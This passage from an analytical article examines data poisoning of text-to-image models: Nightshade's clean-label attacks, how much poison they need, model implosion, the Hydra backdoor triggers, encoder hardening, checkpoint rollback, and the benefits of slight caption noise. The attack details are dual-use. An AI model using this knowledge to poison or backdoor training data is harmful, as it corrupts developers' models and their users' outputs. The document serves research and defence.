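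The bottom row matters most to the wider question of whether poison can degrade a base model. Its rates of 5 or 6 per cent indicate no detectable damage, since clean models score up to 8 per cent. A successful attack on one concept harmed roughly 70 neighbouring concepts to some degree and had no detectable effect on more than 1,900 others. Poisoning many concepts together was a separate experiment, and its result was different.

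The links between related concepts that spread the damage also help protect the model. If poisoning "dog" changes what the model draws for "puppy", then clean pictures of puppies should help keep "dog" intact. This would explain why semantic frequency predicted an attack's difficulty better than word frequency did.

### How clean pictures push back

The team measured this protection directly in the from-scratch model. They added clean LAION pictures related to a target concept, from 5,000 up to 100,000, and found how many Nightshade images it took each time to raise the success rate above 90 per cent. The number rose in a straight line:

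poisoned images needed ≈ 0.02 × clean images related to the concept

With 5,000 clean pictures the attacker needed about 100 poisoned ones, and with 100,000 about 2,000, a ratio of about 0.02 in both cases. Suppose each clean picture pushes the model towards dogs with one fixed strength, each poisoned picture pushes it towards cats with another, and the attack succeeds once the total push towards cats is larger. One Nightshade image then pushes the model about as strongly as 50 clean ones. This simplifies how training works, but it fits the idea behind Nightshade, that consistent examples influence a model more than varied ones.

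Under the formula, the number of poisoned images an attacker needs does not depend on the size of the whole training set. Adding 10 million pictures of buildings does not protect "dog", but adding 10,000 pictures of dogs means the attacker needs 200 more poisoned images. The largest number tested, 2,000 poisoned images, was less than 0.2 per cent of all the training data, far below the 5 to 20 per cent reported for classifiers.

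The line is less reliable at the low end. For an average concept with 2,260 related pairs, it predicts 90 per cent success with 45 Nightshade images. In the main experiment, 50 images gave only 70 to 80 per cent, and Shan describes the rate with 200, a ratio of almost 9 per cent to the related pairs, as above 84 per cent. Perhaps any attack needs some minimum number of images to shift the weights, or perhaps the concepts used for the line were easier than average. Either way, 2 per cent is a rough figure from one small model and can't be assumed to hold for every generator.

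The from-scratch model is also the only one of the four that resembles pretraining, since it was trained on poisoned and clean pictures together from the start. Its results show that an attacker can corrupt a concept by poisoning far fewer than half of its pictures, but needs more poisoned images as the number of clean ones grows. In LAION-Aesthetic, 600,000 captions contain the word "dog", six times the largest number of clean pictures in the test. If the trend stayed linear up to that size, corrupting "dog" would take about 12,000 poisoned images.

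### A hundred poisoned dogs and a hundred clean ones

About 100 Nightshade images were enough to corrupt a concept in the pretrained models. If the 2 per cent relation had applied to all the data those models had been trained on, including 986,000 pairs related to each concept, the attack would have needed nearly 20,000. During an update, only the images in the new batch produce gradients. Earlier images affect the model only through the weights they helped to set, which the update can overwrite.

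The word frequencies in LAION-Aesthetic show how few clean images of a concept the poison had to outweigh. If "dog" appears in 0.1 per cent of captions, a random sample of 100,000 pairs contains about 100 captioned "dog", and 100 poisoned pairs would equal them in number. If the sample is 50,000 pairs, the figure given in the appendix, the poison would outnumber the clean dog pairs by two to one. The same calculation for other words, again with a sample of 100,000, gives the following shares.

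| Concept | Clean pairs naming it | Share taken by 100 poisoned images | Clean related pairs | Share taken by 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 220 | 31% | 1,690 | 6% |
| Portrait | 170 | 37% | 3,280 | 3% |
| Dog | 100 | 50% | – | – |
| Dragon | 49 | 67% | 104 | 49% |
| Fantasy | 40 | 71% | 47 | 68% |
| Alien | 9 | 92% | 12 | 89% |

These shares are estimates, because the team drew its update samples from the wider LAION collection, where the mix of subjects may differ. Most are far above the roughly 2 per cent implied by a slope of 0.02, but the share for a word with as many relatives as "portrait" is only slightly above it. The attacked concepts averaged 986,000 related pairs in about 600 million, or 0.16 per cent, which is about 160 clean related pairs in the update. By the 2 per cent rule, three or four poisoned images should have been enough to overcome them. The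 attack needed about 100, so the earlier training did give the models some protection, but much less than the original 986,000 pictures would have given if they had still been in the training set.

The updates show that about 100 well-made poisoned images could corrupt a common concept when a developer adds a small, random scrape to a finished model. They do not show that 100 such images would have any effect in the original training run, where they would be outnumbered by hundreds of thousands of clean pictures of that concept. Saying that "100 images can break a model trained on 600 million" is therefore misleading, even though the model was trained on that many. Larger updates also dilute the poison. SeFi-Image's continued training used 9 million pairs, which would include about 9,000 dogs at the same frequency, so 100 poisoned images would make up about 1 per cent of that concept.

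Later work from the same Chicago group suggests that the number of poisoned images an attack needs depends heavily on the size of the update. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) updated Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only 12,500 pairs and used false captions as a comparison for their own attack. With 125 falsely captioned images per concept, they reached 85 per cent success on one of their datasets, a rate for which the Nightshade team had needed 750. The poisoned images made up a similar fraction of the update in both tests, at 1 per cent in the later one and 0.75 per cent in the earlier one, or 1.5 per cent if the earlier batch contained 50,000 pairs. The comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues used different pictures and captions and attacked 25 concepts at once, so a quarter of their whole batch was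 poison. Still, if the number of poisoned images alone decided the outcome, it would be hard to explain why a sixth as many achieved the same success rate.

The Nightshade team also tested whether the damage fades once the attacker stops adding poisoned images. They poisoned a concept in Stable Diffusion V2 with 500 images, then continued training the model on clean, randomly chosen LAION images. After 200,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 84 per cent of the time.

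The clean pictures were random and few of them had anything to do with the poisoned concept, which makes the poison's persistence less remarkable than it sounds. At a frequency of 0.1 per cent, 200,000 pairs include about 200 that name the concept. At the 0.16 per cent average for related pairs, they include about 330. Either way, the 500 poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones. The experiment shows that ordinary updates of this size do not remove the poison. A developer who had noticed the problem could deliberately add thousands of clean dog pictures or go back to the version of the model from before the poisoned update, but the experiment tested neither remedy.

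### When the developer uses a different encoder

In the main experiments, the attacker computed the perturbations with the same image encoder as the developer. Real artists have to guess which encoder a developer uses, so Shan and colleagues repeated the attack, making poison for one of their four models and training another on it. They still reported success rates of 72 per cent or more.

Two years later, the Chicago group was much less confident that the poison transfers between models. Wu and colleagues, who include Shan and Zhao, wrote that an attacker needs to know the feature space of the model being trained, and that clean-label poison made for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models". They give this as a reason for trying a different attack, which fools the models that write captions, and report no new transfer experiment to support it. The remark does not cancel the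 2023 result, which is based on measurements, but it is a clear warning from people who know Nightshade well and have no obvious reason to play it down.

Both statements could be true if the encoders in the first test were unusually alike. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* that Stable Diffusion XL's encoder has largely the same structure as its predecessors'. A perturbation that makes one of these encoders represent a dog more like a cat has a fair chance of doing the same in another.

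DeepFloyd is harder to fit into this account. It is a *pixel-space* model, which adds and removes noise in the picture itself and has no separate encoder to compress the image into a latent. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) found that pixel-space models are much more robust to small perturbations than latent ones, even when the attacker has full access to the model. Its experiments attack finished models, not training sets, so they don't directly contradict the Nightshade result. But they make it puzzling that training on a picture of a dog with slightly changed pixels should teach DeepFloyd to draw a cat. An independent replication on DeepFloyd would be especially useful.

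Transfer between encoders matters more to artists than to a well-equipped attacker, who can compute new perturbations for each public encoder. A picture that an artist altered and posted online keeps its original perturbation, and a developer who scrapes it in 2026 may use an encoder that didn't exist when it was posted in 2024.

The available tests on newer models don't settle whether such old poison still works. Wu and colleagues updated FLUX, a generator released in 2024 with a different type of denoiser, on images paired with false captions. None of the images it then generated for the attacked concepts showed them, and Stable Diffusion XL failed 93 per cent of the time. So the newer design is no better at resisting false information that reaches the denoiser. But a false caption works with any encoder, because the picture itself shows the wrong thing. A Nightshade image of a dog does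 show a dog, so if the encoder represents it correctly, it has the same effect on training as a clean picture.

The closest thing to an independent replication is by Lee and colleagues at Korea University, Microsoft, KAIST and DeepAuto.ai. They updated a pretrained diffusion model on 10,000 LAION-Aesthetic images that included some Nightshade images, and counted an attack as successful if a generated picture's CLIP score with its prompt fell below 0.25. With the standard Stable Diffusion encoder, the model was easy to poison even with a low proportion of altered images. In one example, the poison turned cakes into cars. This confirms that another group can make the method work on the kind of encoder it was designed for, but the update was even smaller than the original ones. In some of the tests, 100 of the 10,000 images were poisoned, and if cakes are about as common as dogs, there would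 have been about ten clean images of cakes.

The same researchers then replaced the encoder with a hardened version. They trained the standard encoder further on 100,000 pictures, each perturbed in the way that most disrupted its reconstruction, so that it learned to produce latents from which the decoder could still recover the original. A second part of the loss kept its output for clean pictures close to the standard encoder's, so that existing diffusion models could still use it. With the hardened encoder, the attack success rate stayed low at every proportion of poison they tried. It also stayed low with plainly visible perturbations nearly twice as strong as those used in the encoder's training.

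Hardening the encoder had little effect on image quality. On a standard set of photos, the FID of reconstructed pictures improved from 8.79 to 7.92, while their LPIPS distance from the originals got slightly worse, from 0.14 to 0.15. If the team made its poison with the standard encoder, some of the protection may come from using a different one, which would support the 2025 warning about transfer. An attacker who could download the hardened encoder and compute perturbations for it would be harder to defend against.

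## Poisoning many concepts at once until the whole model fails

Two poisoning attacks can work on the same model with little interference. In the Nightshade tests, Shan and colleagues taught a model to draw cats for "dog" and impressionism for "fantasy art", using 100 images for each, and a prompt that mentioned both gave a cat in a roughly impressionist style. When they poisoned many concepts at once, the pictures for every prompt got worse and eventually looked like noise. This is more damage than one would expect from adding up the effects of 500 separate attacks, since a single attack affects its target and some related words but leaves most others intact.

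### From 100 concepts to 1,000

The team picked nouns at random from the training data and made 100 Nightshade images for each. They trained models with increasing numbers of these nouns poisoned. For each model, they generated 20,000 images from captions in MSCOCO, a standard set of everyday photos, and computed the CLIP score and FID. For comparison, they also scored a program that outputs random noise and AttnGAN, a 2017 generator of an older type called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

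| Model | Concepts poisoned | Poisoned images | Poison fraction (calculated) | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| | 100 | 10,000 | 9% (or 17%) | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| | 250 | 25,000 | 20% (or 33%) | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| | 500 | 50,000 | 33% (or 50%) | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
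| | 250 | 25,000 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| | 500 | 50,000 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9.1% | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| AttnGAN | – | – | – | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | – | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse than the 2017 GAN on both measures. With 500, its FID had moved 94 per cent of the way from the clean model's score to the score for pure noise. The team also tested three prompts that the attack had not targeted: "a person", "a painting" and "seashell". The images were noticeably worse at 250 poisoned concepts and resembled random noise somewhere between 500 and 1,000. The model trained from scratch degraded less, falling to the GAN's level at about 500 poisoned concepts.

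### How much poison it took

The fractions in the table are calculated by adding the poison to the clean data, as Shan and colleagues describe. They would be different if the poison had replaced clean images. The fractions in brackets are based on 50,000 clean images for the update, the number given in the appendix, instead of 100,000.

The whole model failed when poison made up a large fraction of the data, not a tiny one. Stable Diffusion XL dropped below the level of the GAN when at least a fifth of its update was poison, and its output was close to noise when the share was a third or a half. Older research gave the same share, a fifth, for indiscriminate attacks on classifiers. The popular summary that a few hundred Nightshade attacks can destroy a model is accurate for this experiment, but each attack added 100 images to a small batch of training data.

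The from-scratch results are more worrying for a developer. Poisoning 1 per cent of the training data raised the FID by more than five points, and poisoning 2.4 per cent raised it by twelve. These fractions are well below the classifier figures, yet they damaged the whole model. But poisoning 1 per cent of MOSS-Image's 3 billion pairs would require 30 million altered pictures, or 15 for each of Nightshade's first 2 million downloads, and all of them would have to be scraped and kept in the training set.

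Spreading the same fraction of poison over more concepts may do more harm. When about 9 per cent of the training data was poisoned, FID rose by 13.5 for Stable Diffusion XL, with 100 poisoned concepts, and by 27 for the model trained from scratch, with 1,000. This is only weak evidence, because the two models also differ in design, size and training.

Most of the attacked words also had very little clean data. A typical noun appears in fewer than 40 captions in a random sample of 100,000, so 100 poisoned images for that noun would outnumber its clean images in the update.

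Few words are far from a poisoned one. In the single-concept test, about 18 of 2,000 concepts were close enough to the poisoned one to fail most of the time. If the nouns in this test were spread similarly, an average word would have about two poisoned neighbours that close once the team had poisoned 250, each pulling it towards a different wrong object. This could explain much of the damage to prompts the attack didn't target. It doesn't easily explain "seashell", which is far from most other concepts in the text encoder's space but still failed.

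Shan and colleagues offered a tentative explanation but left further analysis to future work. A diffusion model first forms the coarse features of a picture, such as a medium-sized animal, and later refines them into a dog. Many words have coarse features in common, so poison aimed at any one word may slightly degrade the shared features.

### Two graphs that have to match

Ding and colleagues, including Shan and other members of the Nightshade team, studied this question in 2024. Cross-attention, the part of the denoiser that connects words to regions of the picture, is too complicated to analyse directly, so they modelled it as a simpler problem about two graphs (networks of dots joined by lines).

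Each dot in the text graph is a caption's vector, and the line between two dots is weighted by how similar the captions are. The image graph is built the same way from pictures. Learning what words look like means matching every dot in the text graph to the right dot in the image graph. The training pairs serve as example matches. The rest are inferred from a rough prior idea of which pictures suit which captions and the expectation that similar captions go with similar pictures.

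*Alignment Difficulty* (AD) measures how badly a training set fits those two clues:

AD = (α/N) · Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) · Σᵢ,ₖ |D_img(xᵢ, xₖ) − D_txt(yᵢ, yₖ)|

N is the number of pairs, xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its caption. Every distance D runs from 0 to 1. The first part is the average mismatch between an image and its own caption. The second part compares the distance between two images with the distance between their captions, for every combination of two pairs. The weight α was 0.8 in the experiments, so the first part counts for more. A higher AD is supposed to mean that a model needs more capacity to learn the data.

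Suppose a toy training set has ten correct image-caption pairs for each of the words "dog", "cat", "boat" and "chair". The distance between two items is 0 if they belong to the same concept and 1 if they don't, so the clean set has an AD of 0. An attacker then replaces four of the dog pictures with cat pictures but keeps the original captions.

Four of the 40 pictures no longer match their captions, which adds 0.8 × 4/40 = 0.08. Each false pair also clashes with the six remaining dog pairs, which have the same word but a different animal, and with the ten cat pairs, which have the same animal but a different word. The formula counts each of these 64 clashes twice, so the second part is 0.2 × 128/1,600 = 0.016. Poisoning the other three words in turn, with boats for "cat", chairs for "boat" and dogs for "chair", gives these totals.

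| Poisoned words | False pairs out of 40 | First part | Second part | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Dog, cat | 8 | 0.160 | 0.028 | 0.188 |
| Dog, cat, boat | 12 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.280 |
| All four | 16 | 0.320 | 0.048 | 0.368 |

### What the theorem proves

Ding and colleagues proved the general version of this pattern. Suppose the concepts are cleanly separated, each has n pairs, and the attacker replaces m of them in each of C concepts. Then there is a way of choosing the poison for which

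AD ≥ C · [αm/N + 4(1 − α)m(n − m)/N²]

Everything in the brackets is positive as long as some clean pairs remain, so the difficulty grows with the number of poisoned concepts.

However, m stays fixed, so each extra concept adds more poison. Suppose the attacker in the toy example had only four false pairs. Putting all four into "dog" gives an AD of 0.096, and putting one into each word gives 0.098, which is almost the same. The theorem therefore shows that more poison makes the data harder to learn, but it provides very little evidence about whether spreading a fixed amount over many words does more harm than concentrating it.

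Ding and colleagues conjecture that a real model then breaks down. They suggest that, past some point, every word is tied to so many conflicting pictures that the model can't learn them all and falls back on a weighted average. The average of the latents for a dog, a cat and a chandelier, for example, would not decode to a recognizable image.

This is plausible, but other outcomes are possible. A diffusion model trained on poodles and huskies that are both labelled "dog" draws one or the other, not a blur of the two. A model trained on the toy data could likewise draw a dog 60 per cent of the time and a cat 40 per cent. The conjecture also has to assume that the model runs out of capacity, and the theory can't predict when this happens. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold depends on the model and that AD values from different datasets aren't comparable.

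The theory fits the single-concept results. If poison for one word makes up 1 per cent of the data, AD can rise by only about 0.008, so the model can learn the false association about as easily as a true one, without disrupting what it has learned for other words.

AD is an average over the training set, so it depends on the fraction of poisoned images, not their number. This suggests that a large base model would be hard to ruin. The 50,000 images that wrecked Stable Diffusion XL would raise the AD of a billion-image set by about 0.00004. For continued training, however, Ding and colleagues argue that pooling 50,000 new pairs with the base model's original data, more than 170 million pairs, would understate the new pairs' effect, because the update changes the weights directly. They propose a weighted sum of the AD of the old data and the AD of the new batch, but don't give a value for the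 weight.

### Tests on more models and datasets

The 2024 study used 40 poisoned images for each of up to 500 common nouns, fewer per word than the original test. These replaced clean images, so the update stayed at 50,000 pairs and the poisoned fractions are exact. Half of the runs used generated pictures with captions that named a different object, and half used clean-label images made with the released Nightshade code. The team prompted each model with 1,000 nouns, 500 of which were never candidates for poisoning, and counted an image as accurate if its CLIP score exceeded 0.236. About 90 per cent of a clean model's images pass that test.

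The table gives accuracy for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored 90 per cent after an update on clean data.

| Concepts poisoned | Poison fraction | False captions: attacked words | False captions: other words | Clean-label: attacked words | Clean-label: other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 64% | 66% | 81% | 72% |
| 250 | 20% | 43% | 44% | 60% | 62% |
| 500 | 40% | 37% | 34% | 58% | 55% |

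The model did about as badly on words that weren't attacked as on those that were, which is the best evidence that implosion is more than many separate failures. Synonyms explain only a little of this, since 78 per cent of the nouns outside the attacked pool had no synonym in it. Clean-label poison also worked, but using it on 500 concepts did less damage than using false captions on 250. This is a drawback for artists, because the stealthier clean-label poison is the kind they can realistically use.

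In the table cell for 100 concepts and clean-label poison, the attacked words unexpectedly did better than the others, by 81 to 72 per cent. So the model had barely learned the false associations and had got worse at everything else. The training itself might explain part of this. The team set a learning rate of 0.00004 for the poisoned models, following the Nightshade tests, but for training in general they refer to the settings of Rombach and colleagues. If the clean control used a different rate, the comparison mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of the rate.

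AD tracks the damage well within each kind of poison but badly between kinds. Clean-label poison for 500 concepts gave an AD of 0.465, slightly below the 0.470 for false captions on 100 concepts, yet accuracy was lower, at 57 per cent compared with 65. This is probably because the team computed AD with CLIP, which mostly still recognises an altered dog as a dog, whereas the denoiser trains on the latent of something else. The second part of the formula rises with every poisoned word in the toy example, but it fell slightly in the real data, where all of the increase in AD came from the mismatch between pictures and their captions.

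Other base models failed in different ways. After 100 concepts were poisoned, Stable Diffusion 2.1 still matched prompts with 85 per cent accuracy, but many of its images were a single block of colour. The share of images that were both accurate and attractive, by CLIP-based scores, fell from 89 to 18 per cent. Ding and colleagues suspect that its decoder handles unusual latents poorly. They also call Stable Diffusion XL more vulnerable than version 1.5, which is true at 100 poisoned concepts, but at 250 and 500 it produced slightly more usable images.

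The accuracy of a model trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs fell from 76 per cent to 64, 54 and 52. Ding and colleagues again mention 40 poisoned images per word, but the AD values match those of the smaller set almost exactly, which implies 120 per word and the same fractions of 8 to 40 per cent. Replacing the 500 most common nouns with rarer ones, ranked 1,501 to 2,000, made almost no difference, so targeting rare words apparently does not help an attacker break the whole model, although it does help in breaking a single word.

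The most informative result may be from CIFAR-10, where a large fraction of poisoned data was not enough by itself to cause implosion. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, and the team added 3,000 mislabelled pictures to the 5,000 correct ones in each category they attacked. With eight categories poisoned, nearly a third of the data was mislabelled, but the model still drew the two untouched categories correctly 87 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of ten one-word captions, which an ordinary model can learn even when many are wrong. The figures are erratic, though, as the untouched categories scored only 62 per cent when just two categories were poisoned.

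On ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 categories, the team first trained a clean model and then updated it on 5,000 pairs from 100 categories. Every pair in an attacked category was false. With ten attacked categories, or 10 per cent poison, accuracy on the others fell only slightly, from 73.5 to 72.4 per cent. It was 57 per cent when half of the update was poison and 19 per cent when all of it was. Accuracy fell much faster in the LAION tests, where 8 per cent poison reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's accuracy by a quarter. The fraction of poison at which a model fails therefore varies a lot from one setting to another.

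### Outside Chicago

Nobody outside the Chicago group appears to have repeated the original test. The closest work is *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from four Chinese universities. The paper covers backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger word. In its setup, eight attackers retrain a shared copy of Stable Diffusion one after another. Unlike artists, these attackers control the training. They also want to avoid implosion, because users will notice if the backdoors spoil ordinary prompts.

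Wang and colleagues ran Nightshade in the same chain for comparison. On ordinary LAION prompts, accuracy measured by CLIP fell from 96 per cent for the clean model to 81 per cent with 50 concepts poisoned and 57 per cent with 500. People who checked 100 images per model put accuracy at 59 per cent with 500 concepts poisoned. A second group has therefore found that poisoning many concepts at once damages prompts the attack did not target.

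Their poisoned model did not generate noise, however. The FID rose only from 18.7 to 21.6 with 500 concepts, whereas Shan and colleagues had measured 47.4 on Stable Diffusion XL. Prompts containing a trigger still produced the attacker's chosen object 91 per cent of the time, which a model that generates noise couldn't do. The set-ups differ too much for this to refute the earlier result, but it suggests that a model can get many prompts wrong and still produce coherent images.

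Wang and colleagues' own method, Hydra, also bears on the conjecture about capacity. It searches for rare trigger words that interfere with each other as little as possible, retrains the text encoder along with the denoiser, and mixes in examples where the trigger appears beside a correct picture. With 500 false associations in the model, 95 per cent of triggered prompts gave the intended wrong object and 93 per cent of ordinary prompts still worked. Stable Diffusion 1.5 evidently has room for that many as long as they don't contradict what it has already learned. When Wang and colleagues kept the training method but chose the triggers at random, accuracy on ordinary prompts dropped to 25 per cent with only 50 associations, so conflict between examples seems to matter more than their number.

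### Going back to an earlier version

Training an imploded model on clean data repairs it only partly. Ding and colleagues started with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had clean-label poison for 500 concepts and an accuracy of 57 per cent, then trained it further on clean pairs. Accuracy reached 66 per cent after 5,000 pairs and 70 per cent after 10,000. Another 20,000 pairs raised it only to 73 per cent, far below the 90 per cent of a clean model. They did not test larger amounts, so more clean data may restore the model fully.

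Their practical advice is to restore the last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights, from before the poisoned update. Developers save checkpoints routinely and can restore one in minutes, but they lose the compute spent on the update and have to find the poison or drop the new data before trying again. A company would probably catch an imploded model before release because ordinary test prompts produce garbage, while a single corrupted word could go unnoticed much more easily.

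This fix works only if a clean version of the model exists. If a developer trains a model from scratch and the data includes poisoned images from the first batch onward, every checkpoint will have been trained on them, and the only sure fix is to clean the data and start over.

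## Random caption errors in pretraining, and why small amounts helped

Every large training set scraped from the web contains false image-caption pairs that nobody planted. For example, a shop reuses one description for a dozen products, or a blogger captions a photo with a joke. If each of these did as much damage as a Nightshade image, base models would hardly work. In *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained more than 50 models on data with known amounts of random error and found that small amounts made the models slightly better.

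### Wrong labels on purpose

The team used the roughly 1.28 million labelled photos of ImageNet-1K and the 3.3 million captioned web pictures of Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M). In ImageNet, they gave randomly chosen photos the label of another random category. In CC3M, they swapped captions between randomly chosen pictures. They made versions of each dataset with 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the labels or captions wrong.

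They trained a latent diffusion model from scratch on each version and generated 50,000 images with each model. Besides FID, they computed the *Inception Score* (IS), which is higher when a classifier assigns each image to a category with high confidence and the whole set covers many categories. For the caption models, they also computed the CLIP score.

Almost every measure improved at first and then got worse as the errors increased. Chen and colleagues call anything up to 7.5 per cent "slight" but do not say exactly where benefit turns to harm. That point depends on the measure, and IS sometimes stayed above the clean model's score even after it had started to fall. They plotted the scores as curves and printed exact figures for only a few runs, including a clean ImageNet model and one trained with 2.5 per cent wrong labels.

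| Training steps | FID, clean | FID, 2.5% wrong | IS, clean | IS, 2.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 71.5 | 77.9 | 4.9 | 13.7 |
| 50,000 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 71.3 | 64.3 |
| 75,000 | 14.5 | 13.1 | 93.9 | 97.1 |
| 100,000 | 12.7 | 12.2 | 103.3 | 109.4 |
| 150,000 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 170.2 | 175.8 |

Chen and colleagues write that the benefit starts very early in training, but these figures are mixed until 75,000 steps. A late benefit would make sense if wrong labels help mainly by stopping the model from memorising its training data. Going by the paper's batch size and step count, the ImageNet models saw each photo about 70 times. The share of generated images that closely matched a training photo fell when the data contained errors.

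Swapping whole captions is a crude imitation of real errors, which more often affect one object or half a sentence. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) notes that the captioning model behind the generator PixArt-Alpha is markedly prone to hallucination. Chen and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 rewrite CC3M captions with errors at five levels of severity. In another test, they mixed up labels only among the ImageNet categories that also appear in CIFAR-100, a 100-category version of CIFAR-10. Small amounts of both kinds of error helped. They also helped two other kinds of model: DiT-XL/2, which uses a transformer as its denoiser, and LCM-v1.5, a fast generator the team distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The LCM is weaker evidence about pretraining because it learned from a model that already worked.

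The effect carried over to models adapted from these. ControlNet and T2I-Adapter are add-ons that make a trained generator follow a sketch or layout as well as a prompt. Chen and colleagues trained both on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, using outlines of the objects or maps of the regions in each picture. Adapted models had a lower FID and a higher IS when the underlying model's training data was slightly corrupted, but heavier corruption made them worse.

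### Why a little noise can help

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation for a much simpler setting than ImageNet. Each category is a round cloud of points with its own centre, so the whole dataset is a *Gaussian mixture*. The denoiser is linear and has separate weights for each category. They add random noise of strength γ to the vector that represents the label, rather than switching labels.

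In this world they can calculate exactly what the trained model generates. With clean labels, it generates a cloud with the same mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ as the training pictures in that category. With noisy labels, it generates a cloud with

mean = μ̂/(1 + γ²)

covariance = Σ̂ + γ²/(1 + γ²) · ‖μ̂‖² · I

The centre moves slightly towards zero, and the cloud gets wider in every direction. A wider cloud has higher *entropy*, a measure of variety. The increase is proportional to γ²d, where d is the number of dimensions.

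The extra width can also make the output more accurate. A limited sample is, on average, slightly narrower than its population, so a model that copies the sample is slightly too narrow. Chen and colleagues measure the error with the squared *2-Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly the smallest average squared distance that the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other.

In a one-dimensional example, the true values have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the sample has the right mean but a variance of 0.9. With no noise, the squared distance is 0.0026. With γ = 0.15 it falls to 0.0021, because the better spread outweighs the small shift in the mean. With γ = 0.5 it rises to 0.042, mostly because the mean has dropped to 0.8. In general, the gain grows with γ² and the losses with γ⁴, so the net benefit rises and then falls, as in the experiments.

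The theorem guarantees an improvement only if γ is at most around 1/√n, where n is the number of pictures in the largest category. That limit is about 0.03 for ImageNet, and Chen and colleagues put the noise in their experiments at about 0.04. The guaranteed gain is proportional to γ²d/n, so when γ is at its limit, the gain shrinks with the square of n. For a concept with a million pictures, it would be about 600,000 times smaller than for an ImageNet category.

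The theory assumes that the pictures in each category form a round cloud and that the denoiser is linear, with a separate part for each word. Neither assumption holds in real pretraining. The entropy result also requires more pictures per category than there are numbers in a latent, but an ImageNet category has about 1,300 pictures and each latent has 12,288 numbers. More importantly, the denoiser in the theory always fits each picture with the weights of its true category, so the proof covers vague labels but not false ones, such as a dog labeled as a cat.

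The team's follow-up suggests that the benefit does not come from false labels. They kept each label correct but added fresh noise to its vector at every training step, then compared this method with others on ImageNet.

| Change to training | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.44 | 138.5 |
| Dropout | 8.67 | 145.8 |
| Label smoothing | 8.49 | 146.3 |
| Wrong labels, the same throughout | 8.44 | 140.3 |
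| Wrong labels, chosen afresh during training | 8.13 | 143.1 |
| Uniform noise on the label's vector | 7.00 | 170.7 |
| Gaussian noise on the label's vector | 6.91 | 180.8 |

Wrong labels gave about the same FID as dropout and label smoothing, two standard ways to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Noise without any false labels did much better. The gain from noise was smallest for the LCM, whose FID fell only from 23.6 to 22.9. These results suggest that the main benefit was reduced overfitting. A base model that sees each picture only a few times has less to gain from this. To repeat 3 billion pictures as often as these models repeated ImageNet, a developer would have to process about 200 billion examples.

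### When the picture no longer matches the label

Like FID, IS doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt. The main results for the ImageNet models therefore show that slight corruption produced better-looking and more varied images, but not that the images still matched their labels.

Liu and Jin (2026), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with some of the labels replaced at random. They lengthened training in proportion to the errors, so each model saw the same number of correct examples. A separate classifier then checked whether each generated picture showed the requested category.

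| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.1% | 65.2% |
| 9.1% | 84.2% | 54.3% |
| 23.1% | 69.9% | 38.9% |
| 33.3% | 57.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% | 40.6% | 17.0% |

The pictures still looked fine, with FID fairly stable throughout, but they increasingly showed the wrong thing. On CIFAR-10 the random errors did not cancel out, and the models reproduced them at close to their frequency in the data. With 9.1 per cent of labels wrong, a model that copied the mix would score about 85.5 per cent, and the trained model scored 84.2. The damage is large enough that *Guiding Noisy Label Conditional Diffusion Models with Score based Discriminator Correction* (Cong, 2025) proposes a repair for finished models, in which a small extra network steers each picture during generation so that the developer avoids an expensive retraining.

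The CC3M models fit this less well, because their CLIP scores, which do depend on the caption, rose with slight corruption. Captions may be more robust than single labels. Liu and Jin argue that a richer description makes a model less likely to go wrong, although they tested this on translation and summarisation, not images.

*Classifier-free guidance*, which Chen and colleagues used throughout, may also contribute. At each step of generation, the model estimates the noise once with the caption y and once without it (∅), then exaggerates the difference by a factor s:

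ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(y) − ε(∅))

If all categories are equally common, setting s to 2 roughly squares the odds between any two of them. Suppose 9.1 per cent of the pictures labelled "dog" are wrong and are spread evenly over nine other categories. The odds of getting a dog rather than, say, a cat are then about 90 to 1, and guidance raises them to about 8,000 to 1. But if half of the pictures labelled "dog" are cats, the odds are even, and squaring them changes nothing. This calculation is idealised, but it shows how guidance could hide scattered errors while leaving concentrated ones in place.

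### Blurred and low-quality pictures

Nightshade changes pixels, not captions, so research on training with damaged pictures might seem more relevant. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras, Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues (2025) found that pictures developers usually throw away can improve a model. They showed that their method could train models on images damaged by blur, motion blur and JPEG compression. They also used low-quality, synthetic and off-topic pictures to reach a record FID on ImageNet and to improve the quality and variety of a text-to-image model's output.

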